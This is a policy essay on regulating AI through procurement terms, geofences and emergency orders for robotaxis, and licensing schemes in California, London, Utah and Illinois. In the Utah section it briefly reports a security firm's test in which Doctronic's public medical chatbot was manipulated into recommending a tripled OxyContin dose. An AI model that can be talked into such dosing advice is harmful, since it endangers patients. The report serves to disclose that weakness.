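Cheap products escape scrutiny for a similar reason. Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount at their own discretion, usually with a government purchasing card. This limit focuses scrutiny on expensive purchases, on the assumption that they are the riskiest. That works reasonably well for furniture, but an AI subscription costing a few hundred dollars a month could help decide who gets a public service. Adrian said that the IT department struggled to find out about such purchases before employees made them.

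Some cities join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. This saves months of work, but the second city often gets no chance to add terms about AI. Its reviewers may also never ask whether a system that worked elsewhere suits their city.

The last route is through products that have already passed a review. A vendor can add an AI feature to software under an existing contract, sometimes without telling the city. Contractors may also use AI for work that the city thinks people are doing. Federal officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they acquire AI as a service whose outputs the vendor supplies continuously. Such a service can change during the contract even if its name stays the same.

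Cities have found some practical remedies. San José requires an AI review for all new technology purchases that involve AI. Mari, an IT manager in another city, said that her city sends even donations through its central procurement office. Another city added a checkbox to its purchasing software that alerts trained reviewers when staff mark a purchase as involving AI. One city surveyed employees about the tools they were already using, anonymously so that they would not fear punishment, and planned to use the results to shape and enforce its usage policies. For AI features added after purchase, Eslami and colleagues recommend a contract term that requires vendors to disclose them and let the city opt out. But a city can usually add that term only when it signs or renews a contract, and a piggybacked contract may never include it.

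### Stronger contract terms in Australia and Washington

Australia's federal government has written model clauses that put more of the legal risk on the seller. The seller must ensure that its system doesn't discriminate on any ground in Australian anti-discrimination law and doesn't "undermine public confidence in the government", according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*. It must also comply with laws and policies that the government introduces during the contract. A vendor filling in the Coalition's FactSheet describes its product's biases, whereas a seller under the Australian clauses promises a result and can be in breach if the system falls short. The clause on public confidence is so vague that a careful seller might refuse it or charge more.

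Australia's model clauses cover only sellers that use AI while providing a service and sellers that help the government develop a custom tool, according to JD Supra's *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. Clauses for ordinary software with AI built in were still being prepared. That kind of software gave American cities a lot of trouble, and governments have the least room to negotiate when they buy it. The European Union's model clauses closely follow the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so they suit a benefits algorithm better than a writing assistant.

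The General Services Administration (GSA), the United States' central purchasing agency, went further in a draft clause in March 2026. *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would have barred contractors from using government data to train or improve any AI model, including models run by other companies. According to *AI for Government*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government could have run automated tests on a system and suspended it, and a contractor who failed to comply could have lost the contract and had to pay "reasonable decommissioning costs". The draft also made contractors responsible for their subcontractors' and AI suppliers' compliance. A contractor would have had to get commitments from the model's developer before bidding, which the vendors with half-empty FactSheets had not done or could not do.

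The same draft illustrates the risk that strong purchasing terms will reflect the politics of whoever writes them. It included "Unbiased AI Principles" that forbade "partisan or ideological judgments", and a company could have lost its contract over a dispute about what those words mean. By August, GSA was consulting on a later version, whose title referred only to safeguarding data in large language models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, responded in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Even the US federal government, probably the largest buyer any vendor will have, has to consult sellers and revise its terms.

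### Pooled buying

A single city may be too small for a large vendor to care about. The usual answer is for cities to act together, but this gives them less bargaining power than their total spending suggests. Sharma and Adler point out that US state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice as much as the federal government, though that total includes roads, buses and school meals as well as software. The Coalition's members share a form and a template contract, but each signs its own deals, so a vendor that refuses to fill in a FactSheet for one city may lose that sale and still win the next one from a member that doesn't insist.

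Shared standards can help even without a boycott, because vendors have reasons to want them too. Answering one set of questions takes less work than answering hundreds, and vendors have attended the Coalition's open meetings to comment on draft requirements. Small towns may gain the most. Nederland, Colorado, with about 1,500 people, could hardly have written its own AI contract from scratch, but it ran one of the Coalition's working groups. Governments are also pooling other kinds of vetting. In July 2026, GovRAMP (2026) published a common form on which vendors report the AI functions in their products.

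The Coalition also runs a Contract Hub with the company Pavilion, where agencies can find AI contracts that others have signed and, in some cases, join them. This makes piggybacking easier, and much AI already avoids review that way. But a shared contract also passes on the terms its first buyer obtained, so if San José negotiates a right to audit a chatbot, a small town that joins the contract may get the same right without any bargaining power of its own. Contracts without such a right spread just as easily, so the Coalition could do a lot of good by admitting only contracts that meet a minimum standard. Towns would still have to check whether the product suits them.

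Governments can also combine their purchases, which has lowered prices. In September 2026 GSA announced discounted access to ChatGPT for federal agencies. A discount is easier to get than a safety condition, because a company can lower its price without changing its product or disclosing anything.

Pooling probably works best on companies that sell mainly to governments. A firm that makes permit software has few other customers, so if a hundred cities insisted on the same audit clause, it would have to accept the clause or lose much of its market. OpenAI and Microsoft have far more customers outside government. Sharma and Adler concede that such companies may keep the stronger bargaining position, particularly when their technology is in high demand.

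## What can a government achieve by deciding where an AI system may run?

Procurement lets a government bargain only over products it is buying. Control over territory also lets it regulate companies that don't need its money, such as robotaxi companies, which can't operate without a city's roads. How much this control achieves depends on whether the system has to be in a particular place to do its job, and on who keeps it inside the boundary.

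### Declared limits, permit areas and geofences

In California, a robotaxi company sets the first limits on where and in what conditions its cars can drive themselves. It declares these limits, called the operational design domain, when it applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to carry the public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, requires the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside those limits. The company must also list the conditions its cars can't handle, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and describe how a car reacts when it meets one.

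The DMV's approval turns the declaration into a permit area. The company needs a second approval to add a type of road, a new area or extra hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. To get it, the company must show 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe.

A permit area can be much larger than the area a company serves. In November 2025, the California DMV extended Waymo's permit area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and parts of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had no timetable for serving most of the new territory. It also needed approval from the state's utilities commission before it could carry passengers in San Diego.

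Local governments have no say in any of this. The company must tell them in writing which roads it will use, at what times and from what date. It must also certify that its cars are designed to obey local traffic ordinances, and must update the cars by the day a new ordinance takes effect. So if a city closes a street to all traffic, the company must update its cars to avoid it.

The geofence is a boundary in the car's software, which compares the car's position with a detailed map and plans routes only over roads marked as allowed. The company can change the map for the whole fleet at once. But unless the law requires the geofence, the company can also remove it. For example, DJI, the Chinese drone maker, used to program its drones not to fly near many US airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks with warnings that the pilot could dismiss.

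Geofences suit boundaries that don't move, such as a city limit or a class of road. Roadworks are harder, because a crew may close a lane at nine in the evening and move the cones an hour later. Unless someone tells the company exactly what is closed, the car has to recognise the closure from the cones and signs.

### Ordering cars out of an emergency

San Francisco's fire department had 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars by July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Waymos sometimes detected a siren and stopped facing the fire engine, blocking its way. Crews could scan a code on the car to report the problem, but a department spokesman said this worked only some of the time.

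Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, has let dispatchers, police officers and firefighters send a company an "emergency geofencing message" ordering its cars to leave or avoid an area. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, they can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates. They must say how long the order lasts and can extend it. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. It must also have a dedicated phone line, answered within 30 seconds by someone who can stop the car, move it as officials direct or let them move it. The law covers only cars with no human operator inside.

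The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, so clearing the street may take longer. The instruction also doesn't help if a car can't move. On the Fourth of July, three days after the law took effect, several Waymos ran out of battery in San Francisco and had to be towed. A company has 30 business days to set up the channel after an agency asks for it, so a fire department that first asks during a wildfire may not get it before the fire is out.

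The statute sets no fine for ignoring an order, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV also can't approve a larger operating domain until the company certifies that its phone line and other emergency controls meet the law. For ordinary traffic offences, police can write a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The law sets no specific financial or criminal punishment for a company that collects many of these notices (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026).

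A later law, Senate Bill 1246, adds local penalties from 2028 of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). It also requires companies to provide local support. Until then, a company has no duty to send anyone to the scene when its car stalls, according to Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), written for the state's association of cities.

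These laws give local officials a new power in a state where cities have fought robotaxi permits without having a vote on them. A fire captain can now close an area to every driverless fleet without asking a state agency, and the companies must comply by a deadline. The laws may change little in San Francisco. When a local congressman proposed similar rules for the whole country in July, the city's fire chief said that many of the practices were already in use there, and Waymo backed the bill (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). The laws probably matter more to small departments that have never dealt with Waymo.

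The power is also narrow. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action, which leaves out parades, school-hours closures and planned roadworks. An earlier version of the bill would have let local governments keep cars out of construction zones and road closures, according to the office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote it. Legislators dropped that part. For planned works, a company has to learn of the closure some other way or rely on its cars to recognise it.

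### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May while it worked on the software. In June it filed a voluntary recall of 3,871 vehicles with NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. On 29 July it resumed freeway rides in Phoenix and promised that California and other places would follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

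On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Video of the encounter spread widely.

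The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, six days after the Route 101 incident. The order covered both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The spring incidents had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), but these measures had not prevented another incident.

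That finding let the DMV act at once. It must normally give 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit on ordinary grounds, but for an imminent hazard it can immediately shrink a fleet, cut its hours, bar it from a type of road or an area, or require a person in the car. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The choice of remedies matters because a regulator that could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate to take every robotaxi off the road over a problem on freeways. Here the DMV barred Waymo's cars from one class of road, and they kept running on city streets.

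The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Two were in California, and the others were Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Florida and Texas forbid their cities to regulate robotaxis, so neither Miami nor Austin could have ordered the pause itself.

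Waymo had good reasons to stop everywhere. Its cars elsewhere would face the same kinds of closure, so a fault that California had found dangerous was probably dangerous in other states too. If a Waymo had hit a road worker in Texas the following week, a jury would have heard about California's finding. A territorial restriction can therefore have effects outside its territory when it exposes a fault in a shared system. A complaint about noise on a particular street would have given Waymo no reason to change anything in Phoenix.

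### Closing a road is easier than reopening it

The DMV could restrict Waymo's driving model without knowing how it works. It knew that three cars had entered a closed section of Route 101, that similar incidents had happened in May, and that the attempted fixes hadn't worked. It didn't need to find out whether the software had missed the cones, misread them, or seen them and planned a bad route, and it didn't need the training data or an engineer to interpret it. Any government that controls its roads could make the same decision on the same evidence.

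NHTSA's recall addressed the same hazard by trying to correct the software in every affected car, which is the better remedy if it works. But it depended on the company to diagnose and repair the fault, while the zone protected road workers whether or not anyone understood it. Cars were entering closures again five months after the recall.

Waymo's driverless cars may not use the freeways until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo has to submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV had set no date for a decision when the order became public.

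This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model. But the DMV still has to judge the answer, and its ignorance of the model matters much more at this stage. The DMV's rules help somewhat by letting it demand software version numbers and video of incidents, and consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case.

The regulator could also judge the results without examining the model, by counting how often cars meet a closure and stay out. If they passed 300 closures without entering one, the regulator could be about 95% confident, by a common statistical rule of thumb, that the true failure rate was below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take around 3,000 encounters without a failure, in conditions like those the cars will meet later. Calculating a rate from the 13 incidents in the spring would require knowing how many closures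 the cars handled correctly. Waymo can still collect such evidence in California, because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The restriction also pushes passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway onto a slower route or into a car with a human driver. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so if that figure holds on freeways, the ban could lead to more injuries overall. But most of the miles behind the figure were presumably on ordinary streets, since freeway rides had been open to the public for well under a year. Road workers, who did not choose the ride, also bear the risk of a car entering their closure. Closing the freeways to Waymo's cars was reasonable because the fault had recurred and a fix had failed, but the case for it weakens as evidence of a working fix builds up.

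### The government as landlord

Governments own some of the places where robotaxi companies most want to go. San Francisco can't keep Waymo off its streets, but it can keep Waymo out of San Francisco International Airport, because the city owns the airport and state rules forbid passenger carriers to operate at an airport without the airport's permission. The city has this power even though the airport is outside its boundaries, in San Mateo County.

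The airport used its control over access to slow Waymo's entry. Waymo had been seeking permission since 2023, and in March 2025 the airport gave it a temporary permit to map the roads with people driving. A second permit, in September 2025, let Waymo test in phases, first with a specialist at the wheel, then without one for employees only, and finally with paying passengers. When public rides began in January 2026, Waymo had to use the rental car centre, a short train ride from the terminals, rather than the crowded terminal kerb.

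San José, which owns its airport, moved faster. It gave Waymo permission in September 2025, and by November passengers could catch one of the company's cars at the terminals. The two airports are about 30 miles apart and deal with the same company under the same state permit. The difference came from what each airport's owner wanted, and San José's mayor had made a point of welcoming the technology.

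Airports have strong leverage over robotaxi companies because airport trips are among the most valuable in the taxi business, nobody else can offer them, and staff can easily spot a robotaxi stopping in the wrong place. The terms an airport sets are safest if they concern only the airport itself. If San Francisco made airport access depend on how Waymo's cars behave downtown, it would be trying to regulate the streets through its lease, and the state would have grounds to object.

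An owner can set terms only for its own property, but access also depends on the roads leading there. San José's airport may still allow Waymo's driverless cars, but since 11 November they have had to get there without using a freeway.

### Schools and the limits of a boundary

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on student use of generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Education Week reported both in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

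Both districts have tried something similar before, blocking ChatGPT on school networks and devices within weeks of its release in late 2022. New York dropped its block in May 2023.

A school district controls its own accounts, the laptops it lends to students and the wireless network in its buildings. It can stop buying AI products, ask vendors to switch off AI features and filter out the addresses of known chatbots. But a student can bypass the school's filter by using a phone on the mobile network. Los Angeles's ban on phones in school and New York State's similar law make this harder during the day, but students can still use a chatbot to write essays in the evening.

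The robotaxi rules work because the company enforces the boundary. The passenger can't steer the car into a closed area, and the company can redirect every car with one instruction. With a chatbot, the student wants to cross the boundary and the company has no duty to stop them. Teachers can't reliably catch the use afterwards either, because software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing.

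A legislature could in principle require chatbot companies to refuse requests from inside a school. The companies would have to track the location of every user, including children, and students could still disguise where they were. Age limits on accounts would be more practical, but they restrict who may use a product rather than where.

Rules about where AI may run can still work for software if the government controls the devices as well as the building. An exam room without phones keeps chatbots out, and so does a courtroom or secure office with locked-down computers. Most citywide bans on facial recognition avoid the problem by binding the city's own agencies. A school's most dependable option is to have students do graded work in class, writing essays on paper or locked laptops where a teacher can watch. This can keep AI from affecting grades, but it can't stop students from using chatbots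 at home or protect them from what the chatbots tell them.

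## What does licensing the operator add?

California could bar Waymo from its freeways within six days because Waymo held a state permit and wanted to keep it. Without the permit, the state could still have closed a road to driverless cars, but it would have had to pursue each violation separately.

An operator licence permits a named organisation or person to provide a service on continuing conditions. Like a contract, it names a responsible party. A zone limits where a system runs but doesn't make anyone responsible for training staff, answering the phone or reporting a crash. A licence can impose those duties even on a company that sells only to the public, and the company usually has to show that it is fit to provide the service before it starts.

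The threat of suspension gives an operator a reason to meet its licence duties, but only if the authority is willing to carry it out. A parking fine means little to Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, whereas losing a permit in San Francisco would end Waymo's income there. California has suspended a company's permit before, after the company withheld information about a crash.

### The firm, the car and the driver

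A minicab in London, legally a private hire vehicle, needs three licences from Transport for London (TfL), one each for the firm that takes the booking, the car and the driver. TfL can therefore take an unsafe car or a dangerous driver off the road without closing the firm.

A driverless car has no driver to license or check for a criminal record. Drivers also do tasks besides driving, such as helping a disabled passenger into the car or noticing that someone has fallen ill. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, found that the cars on trial were not wheelchair accessible. The Assembly's transport committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers from assault or coercion.

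Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and the scheme built on it divide the driver's responsibilities among companies. The "authorised self-driving entity", probably the developer or the car's manufacturer, will be responsible for how the car drives. The "no user-in-charge operator" will deal with problems on journeys with nobody in the driving seat. The permit holder will be responsible for the passenger service. One company may fill all three roles. The Act will not fully take effect until the second half of 2027, so the government is running a pilot with simpler arrangements.

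| | Minicab | Driverless taxi in the pilot | Driverless taxi under the full Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving? | Licensed driver | Permit holder and its partners; the insurer pays for crashes the car causes | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Who handles breakdowns and other problems? | Driver and firm | Permit holder and its partners | No user-in-charge operator |
| Who looks after passengers? | Driver and firm | Permit holder | Permit holder |
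| Who grants permission in London? | TfL | National agency, if TfL consents | National agency, if TfL consents |

### How Britain's permit works

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants permits for automated passenger services on behalf of the transport secretary. Another national agency decides whether the car can drive itself safely and in what conditions. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the DVSA also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority in every area where it may run. If it resembles a bus service, the DVSA needs consent from the body that controls bus franchises, where there is one.

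A company should first approach the local authority informally, according to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The two can discuss the number of cars, the area, the hours, and whether empty cars will cruise between trips. The company then applies to the DVSA, which asks the authority for consent. The authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it refuses and gives written reasons, the DVSA cannot grant the permit, and the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. If it does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

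This rule stops a council from blocking a service by ignoring the request, but a small council with one busy licensing officer could consent by accident. Councils also receive no income for this work, because the government is charging no permit fee during the pilot. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) reports that 12 of the 17 local authorities that answered a consultation question about this objected, mostly because they worried about the cost of their part in the decision.

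An authority can't attach conditions to its consent, so any change it wants has to be in the application before the DVSA makes its formal request. The Act sets no criteria for the decision, but the guidance suggests considering local transport plans, parking and the type of vehicle. Under the guidance, authorities don't need to judge whether the car drives safely, since the national agencies do that. A council that refused because it distrusted the driving software would probably be easier to challenge than one that refused because traffic was already delaying its buses.

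After granting a permit, the DVSA monitors the service and can change, suspend or withdraw the permit. The grounds include repeated traffic offences, serious disruption to traffic and an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. In urgent cases it can act first and hear objections afterwards. It must notify the local authority of a planned change and consider its views, but doesn't need its agreement.

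*London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reports that Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". TfL's position is a little stronger than that. A company needs fresh consent from TfL to add vehicles, so one that starts with a few dozen cars and wants thousands will have to come back. Pilot permits will also last only 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years.

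Statements in the application can also serve as some local conditions, because the DVSA may act if an applicant has not fulfilled an expectation it stated. If a company writes that its empty cars will park between trips, and they circle central London instead, the DVSA has grounds to restrict its permit. TfL could insist on such statements before consenting, but it would still depend on the DVSA to enforce them.

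### London in 2026

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would bring its service to London in 2026. In January it planned a pilot for April and a public service as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). The government had brought the permit scheme forward to make such launches possible.

TfL was much less keen. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, told the Assembly that driverless services would have to meet the existing minicab rules and that "no driverless vehicle would comply as it stands", according to OnLondon's *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. He believed that TfL could refuse them a licence. But under the Act, taxi and minicab law does not apply to a service that holds a national permit, so TfL's real power is to refuse consent to that permit.

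The permit rules took effect on 15 May, but the first paid rides in a self-driving car, on 3 September, ran under the old rules. Uber and Wayve, a London company that develops driving software, had chosen to license their cars as ordinary minicabs. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to take over, and is legally responsible for the car even while the software drives (Popa 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service began with 12 cars on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*). Later that month, TfL said it had approved the modifications for trials of up to 15 cars.

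TfL has more control over these supervised cars than it would have over driverless ones, because it licenses the firm, the car and the driver and can suspend any of those licences itself. If Wayve removes the driver and moves to a national permit, TfL will lose these powers and keep only its right to consent.

No company had formally applied for a driverless permit in London by mid-October, according to Wright. In July the trade association techUK (2026) referred to pilot applications "now under consideration", but it may have meant informal talks. Waymo was testing about 100 cars in the city, and in September it published a "Vision for London" in which it promised to earn the city's consent. Lyft's Freenow and the Chinese company Baidu began tests in the borough of Brent in July. They expect to carry the public in 2027, but have not said whether those cars will have drivers.

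TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but by October it had given no date. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the missing guidance was holding up the launches. Kersley also blames infighting at TfL, limits of the technology and politics at City Hall. Legally, a company could apply without the guidance, and TfL would have six weeks to answer. However, a refusal would end the application, and a company that will need TfL's consent again every time it expands has good reason not to force an early decision. The lack of guidance has probably given TfL some of the power to delay that the six-week limit was meant to remove.

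### The Assembly's case and the government's

In its report of 12 October, the London Assembly's transport committee was not persuaded that London should welcome driverless passenger services. Companies based their safety claims on American cities, and the committee doubted that those claims would hold on London's complex road network. It also considered the mayor's transport strategy, which aims to cut traffic by 10 to 15% and to have 80% of trips made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. Robotaxis could easily work against both targets if they drew passengers from buses.

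The committee recommended strict safety standards, better arrangements with the emergency services, data-sharing, and monitoring of how far cars travel empty. TfL could ask for all of these in its guidance. But the committee also wanted the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits itself and limit fleet sizes once the full Act takes effect. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also lobbying for more powers and had raised the idea of a cap. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the committee, 42% opposed robotaxis and 29% supported them.

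The government had set out its case for national permits in June. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from an official to the committee's chair, Connick (2026) says that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had recommended them. He argues that existing licences suit driverless cars badly. For example, the line between hiring a car and hiring a minicab disappears if the hired car can drive itself to the customer's destination. He also argues that a national system applies safety standards consistently and gives the decisions to people with the expertise. He says that the government has no plans to change TfL's role but will keep the scheme under review.

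The argument for national safety approval is strong. Few councils could assess driving software, and a car that is safe in Leeds doesn't need a completely new examination in Bradford. London's experience with minicabs also supports a national scheme. Lord complained to the Assembly about "cross-border hiring", in which drivers licensed elsewhere work in London without necessarily meeting its standards. The driverless scheme prevents this by requiring a company to get the consent of every authority where it will operate.

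Expertise is a much weaker reason for national control of fleet sizes than of vehicle approval. TfL knows more than the DVSA about London's congestion, and the number of cars the streets can take does not depend on the software. A sensible division would leave vehicle approval with the national agencies and let TfL attach enforceable conditions on numbers, areas and hours. The government could do this without transferring the whole permit, and has time to do so before the second half of 2027.

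Ministers may be more open to such a change than they were in June. Wright describes the new government under Andy Burnham as uneasy about the pace of the rollout and expects the case for devolving power to appeal to him. In *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026), the London Assembly asked the mayor and TfL on 3 December to research a different model, in which public transport would lead the use of self-driving technology.

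### Utah's prescription renewals

Authority over health care in the United States is divided much as it is for roads. States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and medical devices. Software that makes a medical decision could count as both device and practitioner, much as a robotaxi's software is both equipment and driver.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the health company Doctronic that lets its AI system renew prescriptions. State law normally allows only licensed clinicians to do this. But under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax some rules for a named company, subject to conditions, so such an agreement works much like an operator licence.

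The agreement covers renewals of about 190 common medicines. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The patient must be in Utah, and the system asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. If it finds a reason for doubt, it passes the case to a human doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can issue them without a doctor checking first. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so an injured patient has someone to claim against.

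The review of 250 renewals can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. By the rule of thumb used for Waymo's road closures, finding no serious errors in 250 renewals would show, with about 95% confidence, that the true rate of serious errors was below 1.2%. A system that made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500 would have about a 60% chance of making none during the review, but would make about 100 over 50,000 renewals. Doctors should therefore keep checking a sample for as long as the service runs.

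Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is encouraging, but planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Utah's agreement doesn't allow the system to renew opioids, which offers some protection even if someone gets the chatbot to ignore its instructions. The most useful results would be how often the reviewing doctors overruled the system and how many patients were harmed after a renewal.

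### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Illinois used licensing to keep a human in charge of therapy. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, only a licensed professional may provide therapy in the state, and nobody may offer or advertise AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and to take notes if the client consents. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

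Illinois needed no authority over AI developers to pass this law, because states have long decided who may practise a health profession. The law also avoids the difficulty of testing a chatbot's skill as a therapist, since no chatbot can qualify. But it would ban good AI therapists along with bad ones, in a country where many people can't find or afford a human therapist.

The Illinois law applies to products that companies present as therapy. At least one therapy app, Ash, responded by blocking users in the state. A general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy is largely outside the law, even if users regularly talk to it about their depression. People who lose a therapy app may turn to a general chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards for someone in crisis than a product designed for therapy. The law could therefore remove products advertised as therapy without reducing the number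 of people who rely on AI for it.

### Does licensing protect the public or existing businesses?

Licensing has often served the people who already hold licences. For decades New York City limited the number of its yellow taxis, and by 2014 the right to run one had sold for more than $1 million. The price reflected scarcity, which meant higher fares and longer waits for riders. The Obama White House reviewed the research on occupational licensing in 2015 and found that licences raised prices and that most studies showed no improvement in quality or safety.

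In London, too, the minicab trade wants driverless taxis restricted. Liam Griffin, head of the firm Addison Lee, asked for a minimum price for them and a limit on their permits "in the first instance". The IWGB, a union that represents minicab drivers, wants Khan to refuse permits altogether, mainly to protect jobs. The drivers' worry is understandable, as Khan has said there are 120,000 of them in London. But a permit system is a poor way to protect them, because it would leave passengers with higher fares and fewer cars. The retraining and job-search help that the Assembly has called for would deal with the harm more directly.

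Licensing can also protect large or early robotaxi companies from competition. Waymo can afford lawyers, safety reports and months of talks with every council, but a start-up may not be able to. If TfL limits the number of robotaxis and gives the places to the first companies to arrive, those companies will become the new incumbents. The government's fee waiver in the pilot helps smaller applicants a little, although taxi firms complained that their new competitors would get free permits while they paid for theirs.

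Without a licence, responsibility for an automated service can easily fall on the wrong person. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge Uber. London's supervised service carries a similar risk, because the driver is responsible for software that someone else wrote. Putting a licensed person in charge ensures that someone is responsible, but that person may have little control over what goes wrong. Britain's driverless permit and Utah's agreement place more of the responsibility on the company, which can change the software or withdraw it.

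These objections and replies concern different licence conditions. Insurance, a staffed phone line, published reports and the possibility of suspension make a company answer for its failures, and they cost a competent newcomer fairly little. Minimum prices mainly protect competitors. Fleet limits are harder to judge, because too many cars of any kind can clog a city. Lord told the Assembly that minicab numbers, at about 130,000, were already heading towards "unsustainable" levels and that the government had not acted to cap them. A limit on robotaxis alone would do little about congestion while minicab numbers kept rising, and it would shield the minicab trade from competition. If the government gives TfL the power to limit fleets, that power should cover both robotaxis and minicabs.

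## What can be gained by making data-sharing a condition?

A government that can't see a company's records may never learn that the company has broken the terms of its licence, so many governments make operators share data as a condition of the licence. Governments may also need terms for the data they give vendors, because a vendor that needs public records to do its job could also use them to train a model.

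### What a scooter company sends the city

In 2017, companies began offering rental e-scooters in Los Angeles, and riders left them all over the pavements. The city responded in 2018 with a permit scheme. To get a permit, a company had to send the city data through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a standard format that lets a city read several companies' records without building a separate system for each. The format covers trips and the status of each vehicle, according to the *OMF MDS Privacy Guide for Cities* (2020) from the Open Mobility Foundation, which now oversees MDS.

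In Los Angeles, a scooter company's system reports in real time where and when each ride starts and ends, and the company has 24 hours to send the route. The company doesn't send the rider's name. These records let a city count the scooters on its streets, find the ones that nobody has moved for a week, and check whether a company serves poorer districts. In 2019 Los Angeles suspended the permit of Jump, Uber's scooter and bike business, for refusing to send locations in real time.

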